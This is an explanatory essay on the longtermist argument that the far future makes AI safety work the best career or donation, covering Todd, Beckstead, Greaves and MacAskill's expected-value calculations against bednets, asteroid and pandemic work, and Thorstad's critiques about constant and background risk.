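# The long-term value thesis: does the far future decide which AI work matters most?

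## What does the long-term value thesis claim?

The long-term value thesis is the claim in moral philosophy that anyone who wants to do good impartially, giving people equal weight wherever and whenever they live, should regard the course of the long-run future as the main thing at stake in present choices. Philosophers with ties to Oxford developed the idea, and it spread through effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to help others. Some members use the thesis to argue that a talented graduate should work on artificial intelligence (AI) rather than, say, global health.

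Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, apply the argument to one person's choice of career. Adam, a young graduate, can train as a development economist and work on poverty in poorer countries, or as an AI safety researcher and try to make AI systems do what people intend. Greaves and MacAskill think the AI career is better in expectation, for much the same reasons they rank AI safety above poverty relief as a use of money. "Better in expectation" means having a higher expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives.

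The thesis therefore bases advice about what to study on a claim about the next million years. Whether the claim can support that advice depends on which version is meant, because supporters have stated stronger and weaker ones.

### Todd's statement

The name comes from a 2017 essay by Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact. The essay was published as *Why our impact in millions of years could be what most matters* and also circulates as *The value of the distant future*. Todd starts from the premise, which most people accept, that future generations deserve some concern. He adds that far more people could live in the future than live now. He concludes that anyone who wants to help people in general should make it their key concern "to ensure that the future goes well in the long-term".

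Todd's argument assumes that more of a valuable thing is better than less, and that the future could hold much more of it. He says this applies to more than the number of people. Someone who cares about justice, knowledge or art can also expect that a long-lived and wealthy civilisation could have much more of it than the present world. Todd does not assume that the future will be good. If it could contain far more suffering than the present, that is a further reason to care how it unfolds.

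Todd limits the claim to what matters most and treats what to do about it as a separate question. The best way to help future people might be to improve health and education for people alive today. In that case the thesis would change the main reason for that work but not the work itself, so someone who fully accepted the thesis could still become a development economist.

Todd also limits the thesis by calling the long-run future our "key, but not only" moral concern. He thinks there is a good chance he has missed a consideration that would overturn the argument, and he gives some weight to moral views that favour people who already exist. The thesis is about what matters insofar as someone is trying to help others in general, which is hardly anyone's only aim. He leaves aside what people owe to their friends and families.

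### Where the thesis came from

The argument predates its name. Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that the worst thing about a nuclear war that killed everyone would be the loss of all the lives and achievements that would otherwise have followed. He thought this a greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

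Bostrom also supplied the idea of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-run potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it.

The first book-length defence is a doctoral dissertation. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, claims that "from a global perspective" what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general trajectory of our descendants over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. His reasoning in outline:

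1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the actions open to humanity would be expected to shape that future in "not-ridiculously-small" ways. An improvement of one part in a million, in expectation, is large enough to count.
4. If the future is worth that much and we can shape it to that degree, then shaping it well is what matters most.

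The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premises 1 and 3 are largely empirical. Most of the ethical assumptions are in premises 2 and 4, because a long future is worth an astronomical amount only if the value of later periods adds up in the right way.

Beckstead uses the world's "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how things unfold over time. He suggests picturing graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Speeding up progress means reaching the same points on these curves sooner. His example is Thomas Edison's light bulb, which somebody else would have invented later if Edison hadn't. A trajectory change is a lasting change in the curves themselves, that is, in how good the future is at each time. His example is the United States Constitution, which was written by particular men, could easily have been a different document, and is now hard to alter. An existential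 catastrophe is the extreme case of a trajectory change.

Suppose humanity has a billion good years ahead, with a fixed end date. Reaching those years one year sooner adds one billionth to their total value, while making every year one per cent better adds as much value as ten million extra years. Todd concludes that speeding up progress is an unpromising way to help the far future, and adds that the world already spends about a trillion dollars a year on research and development.

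If Adam instead became a development economist and helped a poor country grow faster, people there would feel the effects for decades. On this way of counting, much of the long-run effect may be a speed-up, though it may also be more than that. In an example of Beckstead's, curing a child's blindness helps the child and also many others, through everyone the child goes on to affect. He calls these indirect benefits ripple effects, and he concedes that nobody knows how far into the future those of ordinary good works reach, or how favourable they are.

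Beckstead is more cautious than his title suggests. He compares only how good the consequences are for the world, and leaves aside what the present generation owes to later ones. He does not claim great confidence in his thesis. He also limits it to priorities for the world as a whole, which is what he means by "from a global perspective". He thinks the general claim is harder to justify for particular individuals, because what it would be best for each of them to do could vary much more. Within months, Todd's *How important are future generations?* (2013) introduced the argument to people choosing careers.

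### Strong longtermism

The word "longtermism", which MacAskill proposed in 2017, soon displaced Todd's label. Greaves and MacAskill use "strong longtermism" for a precise version of the thesis. They first separate a claim about how good our options are (axiological) from a claim about what we ought to do (deontic). They defend both, but the first carries most of the argument. It applies to "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and in those situations it has two clauses:

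1. "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
2. Every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Here, the far future means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from the decision. If a dam built today burst in 2150, the harm would fall in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a baseline in which the money or time is wasted. They judge options by their prospects, given the information available at the time of the choice, not by how things turn out.

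Both clauses are necessary. Suppose malaria nets were the best option both for this century and for later ones, but did most of their good in this century. The first clause would be true, since the best option overall would also be best for the far future. But it would be odd to call the far future the main thing at stake, and the second clause excludes this case.

Greaves and MacAskill derive the two clauses from a simpler condition, the benefit ratio. It holds when the largest far-future benefit available without net harm in the near future is many times the largest near-future benefit available. Suppose, for example, that the most good anyone can do in the near future is 1 unit, and the most good anyone can do in the far future without net near-term harm is 100. The best option overall is then worth at least 100. Any option within ten per cent of the best must be worth at least 90. At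 most 1 unit of that can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future, as the second clause requires.

Proving the first clause takes one more step. Suppose there were also an option with a far-future benefit of 1,000 and a near-term harm of 950. It would be worth only 50 overall, yet its far-future benefit would be much larger than that of the best option overall. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove the first clause only for a set of options that excludes those with net near-term harm. They regard the exclusion as innocuous for their purposes.

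"The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues only that the far future matters most when a society or an individual decides how to spend money on any cause, and when an individual chooses a career. It counts these as the most important decisions because so much welfare depends on them. Strong longtermism could therefore be true even if the far future didn't matter most in any other decision.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) think that the standard argument, if it works, establishes only that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. It does not follow that the far future matters to everyday choices such as what to have for breakfast. The case for more resources might also stop holding once about two per cent of world output went to well-chosen work on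 those risks. Even this minimal version covers Adam, so he can rely on it without accepting that the far future settles nearly every decision, provided that the opportunities in AI safety are as good as the argument requires when he would take them up.

### What 80,000 Hours now claims

80,000 Hours, which published Todd's essay, has since replaced it with a milder one. *Longtermism* calls improving the prospects of all future generations "among the most morally important things we can do". Its argument has three premises: we should care how the lives of future individuals go, there could be a vast number of them, and we have an opportunity to affect how the long-run future goes.

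"Among the most important" is much weaker than "the key concern". Relieving poverty could also be among the most important things we can do, in which case the claim would not favour either of Adam's careers. 80,000 Hours says explicitly that longtermism by itself does not tell anyone how best to help the future. It puts risks from AI at the top of its list of pressing problems, and in 2025 it shifted its strategy further towards AI, but those judgements also rely on premises about AI that are not part of longtermism.

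### From the thesis to a career

Getting from a claim about the far future to a recommendation for Adam takes at least six assumptions.

1. The future is large. In expectation, far more of what matters lies ahead than exists today. If extinction is likely soon whatever anyone does, this is false.
2. Effects last. What people do now still makes a difference centuries later. A safety technique that another laboratory would have found two years afterwards might leave the far future much as it would have been.
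3. Their direction can be judged. Greaves and MacAskill raise the case of a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, because the benefits of science had not occurred to anyone. Lasting influence is no help to a person who cannot tell whether it is for the better.
4. The moral principles hold. The sums treat welfare as equally valuable whenever it occurs, and they let a small chance of a huge benefit outweigh a modest benefit that is nearly certain. Where the benefit is preventing extinction, they also count the absence of future happy people as a loss, which many ethicists dispute.
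5. AI is the best lever. Asteroids, pandemics and bad political institutions could shape the far future too. Greaves and MacAskill even allow that handing out malaria nets might be the best way to make the far future go well, though they think it unlikely.
6. This person is well placed to pull it. Greaves and MacAskill argue at length about money and then extend the result to careers in a single paragraph, noting that the two decisions differ. A donation buys the same thing whoever gives it. An hour of research depends on who is doing it, and Adam may be a gifted economist and a mediocre AI researcher.

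Any one of these claims can be false while the other five are true. A critic who thinks that effects on the far future are unforeseeable can still accept that the future is enormous. A committed longtermist can decide that work on pandemics would do more for the far future than work on AI, or that AI is the right cause but Adam should do a different job.

The thesis can still hold if its assumptions are uncertain. Suppose someone gives each of the six assumptions an independent four-in-five chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is then about one in four. If AI work would do a thousand times as much good as development economics when all six are true, and no good otherwise, its expected value is still about 250 times as great. Supporters of the thesis rely on this kind of reasoning, and it is fair for some doubts. Uncertainty about how long humanity will last, or how long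 an effect will persist, reduces the expected benefit but may still leave it large.

The thesis works less well in other cases. If AI safety work is about as likely to make the far future worse as better, a larger future increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit, so it doesn't favour either doing the work or avoiding it. Someone who rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by vast values has no reason to accept the result. And if Adam would take a job that a better researcher would otherwise have filled, his contribution could be negative, no matter how many people will live in the future.

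## How is the case for AI work calculated?

Greaves and MacAskill compare two ways of spending $100. Buying mosquito nets saves lives soon, and researchers have measured the effects. Paying for AI safety work makes a catastrophe slightly less likely and so saves, on average, a tiny fraction of all the lives that would follow if it were avoided. The comparison depends on four numbers. There is much data on the cost of saving a life today, but little on how many lives the future holds, how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how much spending can reduce that risk.

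### How many lives might follow

Benchmarks for how long humanity might last differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Humans have already survived for 200,000 years, from which one can infer at least another 87,000 before natural causes end the species. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years, and Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Future population is also uncertain. The UN expects it to level off near 11 billion around 2100, but settling other planets would remove Earth's limits on growth. Digital sentience, meaning conscious software, might also remove them, since it could live where humans can't. Greaves and MacAskill count digital beings as future lives if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

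The calculation uses six scenarios from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021). The population figures are meant to be conservative for each scenario.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
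| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

For comparison, about 10¹¹ people (100 billion) have ever lived.

The calculation uses the expected number of lives. Because the scenarios differ by so many powers of ten, the largest one given a non-negligible probability tends to determine the total. Suppose someone gives a 0.01 per cent chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way and is otherwise sure that humanity will stay on Earth for a million years. The Milky Way scenario contributes 10³² expected lives and the Earth scenario contributes 10¹⁴, which is negligible by comparison. Pessimism has a much smaller effect. Even a 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the total.

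Newberry arrives at an expected total of about 10³⁰, and still about 10²⁸ on extremely pessimistic views of the larger scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ and say that any reasonable estimate is at least that high. This looks cautious beside Newberry's total, but a person who gave the largest scenario in the table one chance in 10²¹ would already reach it. Greaves and MacAskill are sympathetic to the worry that tiny credences in speculative scenarios would then be doing all the work. They therefore run every calculation on three estimates:

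- The main estimate is 10²⁴ lives.
- The low estimate is 10¹⁸. It corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of the Solar System scenario without digital life, and no chance of anything larger.
- The restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) reaches 10¹⁴ expected lives another way, by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the full billion years, with the same 10 billion lives per century. But 10¹⁴ isn't a lower bound, because there would be only about a tenth as many lives if humanity lasted just the 87,000 years.

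### What $100 buys now

Greaves and MacAskill base their near-future estimate on insecticide-treated bednets, which saved a life for about $4,000 according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the good that money can do in the near future, though some more speculative project might do better. They leave out any effects bednets have on the far future, and they also leave out work to prevent the suffering of farmed animals because it would require comparisons between species.

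The price of saving a life has changed little. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the nets GiveWell supported in 2022–2024, or 0.018 lives per $100, and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, or about 0.029. An error of this size hardly matters when the calculation's other inputs vary by factors of thousands or more.

### The AI calculation

A long future matters to the comparison only if money spent now can affect it. In a recorded talk, *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves (2019) uses a simple model to show how small that influence could be and still decide the comparison. Suppose the near future lasts a thousand years and the far future about a million. Near-term effects then decide which option is better only if the average difference an action makes at a given time is about a thousand times smaller in the far future than in the near future. Greaves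 adds that the model does not show that anyone has even this much influence, and that evidence for it has to come from particular cases.

AI is the case that matters for Adam, and Greaves and MacAskill calculate its value in a few steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century is 0.1 per cent.
2. Well-targeted spending of $1 billion would avert 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.
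3. So $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.1 per cent × 1 per cent, which is 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000.
4. $100 is one ten-millionth of $1 billion. If every dollar does equally well, $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²).
5. Multiplied by the number of future lives, this is worth one trillion lives on the main estimate, one million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted estimate.

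Even the smallest of these results is 4,000 times what nets achieve. That is enough to meet the benefit-ratio condition, even if another long-term option would do better.

Some of the inputs are better supported than others. Surveys of expert opinion had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at between 1 and 10 per cent, so the figure of 0.1 per cent is deliberately low. Greaves and MacAskill cite no source for the claim that $1 billion would avert 1 per cent of catastrophes, and they acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The calculation also assumes that the effect of averting a catastrophe lasts and that risks after this century are low. If those risks were high, something else would soon end the future that AI safety had saved.

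### Where the result reverses

The comparison comes down to one inequality. AI safety does more good than nets if

N × p × f > B ÷ c

where N is the expected number of future lives, p is the probability of catastrophe, f is the share of that probability removed by a budget B, and c is the cost of saving a life now. If the two sides are equal, the options break even. For a budget of $1 billion and a cost of $4,000 per life, the right-hand side is 250,000 lives. On the restricted estimate, p × f must therefore be more than one in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill's own inputs make it one in 100,000.

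They also give a set of inputs on which their argument fails. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the risk of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, and $100 spent on nets saves 25 times as many. All three inputs have to be this low. If the risk is 0.001 per cent but $1 billion removes 1 per cent of it, $100 saves one life. If the risk is 0.1 per cent and $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of it, $100 saves a tenth of a life, which is still four times as many as nets save. With the low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives, AI safety is far ahead even on the pessimistic values for both the risk and the effect of spending.

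Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of inputs unreasonable, though they admit that the issue is contentious and have some sympathy with the objection that the numbers are arbitrary. The objection is stronger against the estimated effect of spending than against the estimated risk. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 has to explain why so many researchers are wrong, but surveys of how dangerous AI is can't settle how much spending would reduce the risk. A person could think that an extra $1 billion would remove only one part in 100,000 of the risk just because they believe the problem is either very hard or likely to be solved anyway.

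An earlier draft shows how freely the inputs can be chosen. The critical essay *against longtermism* quotes its passage on preventing a repressive world government. The draft used one quadrillion (10¹⁵) future lives, assumed that grants could raise average well-being under such a government by 0.1 per cent, and gave that effect a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting until the end of civilisation. The resulting estimate was 100 lives for $10,000. Round numbers like these stand in for "small but not absurdly small", and someone with different intuitions could change each of them by a factor of ten or a hundred without contradicting any evidence.

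Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism could survive even if AI safety work doesn't have large enough expected benefits for the far future, as long as another option does. Society could pay for research into which long-term projects work, or put money in a fund that waits for a good opportunity. For example, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with the last of it to be paid out after 200 years, and by 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million. This fallback would not support the case for an AI career, because such a fund can be run without AI safety researchers.

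### Asteroids and pandemics

There is better data on asteroid detection. NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in the 1990s, and by 2012 it had cost $71 million and found over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. In over 99 per cent of the sky, it had found all those at least ten kilometres wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by an asteroid that large would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Finding any that remain would cost up to $1.2 billion, and the chance that one of them hits Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million.

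For pandemics, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts from published estimates of the chance of extinction over the next century. The estimates come from three methods and range from one in 600,000 to one in 50. The paper sets aside the method that gives the highest risk and averages the other two, which gives about one in 22,000. It then assumes that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems around the world would reduce that risk by 1 per cent.

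Lives saved per $100, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures:

| Option | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey, already done | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

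Further work on asteroids and pandemics saves more lives per dollar than bed nets on the two larger estimates of how many lives the future holds, but not on the smallest. Pandemic work only just falls short there, since before rounding it saves 0.018 lives per $100, the same as nets at GiveWell's more recent price. The Spaceguard Survey beats nets on all three estimates, but nobody can fund it again. So if the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, AI safety is the only one of these options still open to donors that clearly beats nets, though it also has the least evidence about what money achieves.

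There is also some reason to doubt AI's lead over pandemics. On these figures, AI safety does more than 5,000 times as much good per dollar, however many lives the future holds. A factor of about 22 comes from the higher assumed risk. The remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that $1 billion removes as large a share of AI risk as $250 billion removes of pandemic risk. But $250 billion is the top of the expected cost range for a very broad programme that isn't aimed specifically at preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill chose it to make a cautious comparison with nets. Cautious estimates can show that AI safety and biosecurity each beat nets without showing which of the two is better, so the calculation gives Adam little reason to prefer AI to biosecurity.

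Estimates of the value of asteroid defence vary widely. Greaves and colleagues cite an older proposal for a $20 billion deflection system that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the system would save one life per $400, or 0.25 lives per $100. The table's figure for further asteroid detection is about 9,000 times lower, though it assumes the same number of future lives and comes from a paper published in the same year as theirs, with two of the same authors. The estimates differ because they evaluate different projects and assume different levels of remaining risk. Since figures for asteroids can differ this much, those for AI are unlikely to be more reliable.

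It is disputed whether preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective compared with other ways of doing good. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that it is not under standard population models.

### Newer figures for risk and spending

The calculation dates from a 2021 working paper. A chapter with the same title and authors appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., 2025). The risk of catastrophe and the amount of money already going to AI safety are the inputs most likely to be out of date.

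For the level of risk, Greaves and MacAskill relied on a survey of 352 AI researchers and another of people at a conference on global catastrophes. Both had a median of 5 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and again found a median of about 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly bad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at about 0.4 per cent. These estimates are all above the 0.1 per cent used in the calculation, but they are opinions about something that has never happened, and they predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

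Sceptics can respond that the arguments behind such opinions are weak. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about speculative future threats may make causes such as poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. They do, but whether those causes come out ahead depends on how far the doubts lower the estimated risk. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives and $1 billion still averts 1 per cent of catastrophes, the risk has to fall below one in four million before bed nets save more lives per dollar. An argument that makes catastrophe a hundred times less likely than Greaves and MacAskill assume doesn't lower the risk that far.

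Another approach is to estimate how much removing the risk would be worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this using a model of economic growth with a benevolent planner. Even with the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of the world's consumption every year to avoid existential risk. This figure is the value of eliminating the risk. It is not evidence that any particular amount of spending would eliminate it, and the original calculation has the same weakness.

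Spending matters because the most promising projects tend to get funded first. Greaves argues that most donors and governments care more about the near future, so they have funded the best projects for improving it and left some of the best projects for the far future unfunded. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill noted that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, spent under $30 million a year on them. The field has other funders, and *The Economics of p(doom)* cites about $50 million in total spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and about 400 people working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) in 2022. The field changes quickly, so these figures are probably out of date.

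As spending grows, the next dollar does less good. Commenters on *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggest that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk. Doubling the total then halves the value of an extra dollar. Suppose yearly spending had grown twentyfold since 2020, to $1 billion. On the restricted estimate, $100 would then save about 5 lives instead of 100, still some 200 times as many as $100 spent on bed nets. More funding therefore weakens the case but doesn't overturn it unless the total becomes enormous. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would hold if 10 per cent of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

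### From donations to Adam's career

So far the calculation concerns a society with billions to spend. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to one person, an imagined philanthropist called Shivani. If $1 billion reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, her $10,000 reduces it by about one in ten billion. The good she could do in the near term shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of long-term to near-term benefit stays the same.

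This works only if a small donation does its proportional share of the good a large one would do. Greaves and MacAskill think small donations usually do at least that much, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first and later money does less good. Returns can instead increase in a very young field, where a few people can achieve little until others join them. One Forum commenter suspects that AI safety had increasing returns only up to the first $100 million or 100 people, and the field had passed 100 people well before 2022.

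Greaves and MacAskill then apply the same reasoning to Adam. One can test this by pricing his work. Suppose an AI safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, and Adam works for 40 years. If his work is worth what it costs, it is equivalent to an $8 million donation, which is worth 8 million lives on the restricted estimate. The same sum spent on nets would save 2,000 lives.

The comparison differs for labour in two ways. First, if one candidate turns down a job, another usually takes it. If the next candidate would do the job 95 per cent as well as Adam, then by taking it he adds only 5 per cent of the value, or 400,000 lives. A donation can also displace other donations, but a charity can accept Shivani's without refusing anyone else's.

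The other difference is that nets are a benchmark for spending money, whereas Adam is choosing a career. A good development economist might help to change a government's policy, and a 1 per cent chance of a reform that saves a million lives saves 10,000 lives in expectation, five times what the $8 million would achieve through nets. Greaves and MacAskill give an upper bound on what money can do in the near term, but their argument for Adam also needs an upper bound on what a career can do, which they don't give.

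With these invented but not outlandish numbers, the AI safety career is still worth more than the economist's, at 400,000 lives against 10,000. If $1 billion would avert only 0.01 per cent of AI catastrophes instead of 1 per cent, the AI career would be worth 4,000 lives, and Adam should become an economist. This reversal depends on the restricted estimate of future lives, but not on believing that AI is safe. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the AI career would be worth 40 million lives even at 0.01 per cent, far more than any ordinary career could save. Adam's choice would then depend on whether he is willing to base it on a one-in-a-billion chance of a settled Solar System.

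## Does a high risk of catastrophe make preventing one more valuable?

People who recommend AI safety work often start from how likely disaster is. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate of human extinction by the same date among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference was 19 per cent. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk often makes reducing it less valuable. If humanity runs a high risk every century, it probably won't last long, so surviving this century's dangers is worth much less than the estimates of future lives suggest.

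Thorstad grants his opponents the use of expected value and the view that extra happy lives make the world better, so the dispute is about the facts and the arithmetic.

### The constant-risk model

Thorstad borrows a simple model from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each carries the same chance of extinction, r. Extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe in the model, so nothing of value comes after one. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

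v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth as much as four centuries if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it secures this century's value plus a chance of each later century: v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.
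3. The gain is f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

If the risk of catastrophe is the same every century, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is equally valuable whether the risk is high or low. Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20 per cent, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points and survival brings an expected five more centuries, so the gain is 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 2 per cent, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 points, but survival brings an expected fifty more centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain just one century.

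Comparing cuts in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further. One might prefer that comparison because halving a large risk is arguably harder than halving a small one. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5 centuries when it is 0.2 per cent. Assuming a permanent cut doesn't help the pessimist much either. Lowering a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

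Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent gains 200 centuries instead of 0.1. This is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The cut is worth this much only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The table gives the value of the cut in centuries.

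| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. The other will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die before then, so would do better to enjoy the time left.

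### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might hold more people with better lives, so a constant v is probably too pessimistic. Thorstad tries letting the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, to its square, or to its cube. Cubic growth is roughly what one would expect if humanity spread through space in all directions at a fixed speed. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth, in present centuries:

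| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

If the value of each century grows over time, reducing the risk of catastrophe is always worth more than it would be without that growth. Growth adds far more value when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive to the later, more valuable centuries.

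A sudden jump in value could have a bigger effect than any of these curves. Suppose humanity settles the Solar System ten centuries from now, and the number of lives per century rises from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁹ and stays there. Even with a constant 20 per cent risk, the same 10 per cent cut is then worth about as much as ten million centuries like the present one. If settlement takes a hundred centuries instead, it adds only about 0.02 of a present century to the value of the cut, because humanity would almost certainly be extinct by then. Thorstad argues more generally that expansion has to begin soon to help the pessimist. Constant high risk therefore doesn't rule out an astronomically valuable future, but the pessimist has to rely on very rapid expansion instead of a very long future.

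### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to figures that longtermists have published.

The first mistake concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives in total. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that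 many longtermists estimate for this century. People alive today also have little control over the risks of distant centuries. Bostrom's figure could still be right for a reduction in this century's risk alone if later risks are negligible, so this correction depends on rejecting a time of perils.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk that something else ends humanity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what the $250 billion programme in Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures would achieve, assuming that humanity, if saved, would have a million years ahead of it. Using the middle of their three estimates of biological risk, they put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this with a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century and gets $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century,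 rather than in every later century as well, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He compares these figures with a benchmark of about $100 for global health.

The two changes together make the programme about 2,000 times less cost-effective, but only about 100 times less if the background risk is 1 per cent per century. In that case, on the highest estimate of biological risk, the programme costs $13 to $50 per year of life and is still more cost-effective than global health work. The size of the correction therefore depends mostly on the background risk, and it is largest for people who think the other risks are highest.

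The third mistake is to assume that humanity will be as numerous as its environment allows. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people living on Earth for another 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. But fertility has fallen in most of the world, and many rich countries have been below the replacement rate of about two children per woman for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That projection reduces MacAskill's total more than a millionfold. It would reduce Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives about 3,000-fold, and $100 spent on AI safety would then save about 0.03 lives, roughly as many as $100 spent on bed nets.

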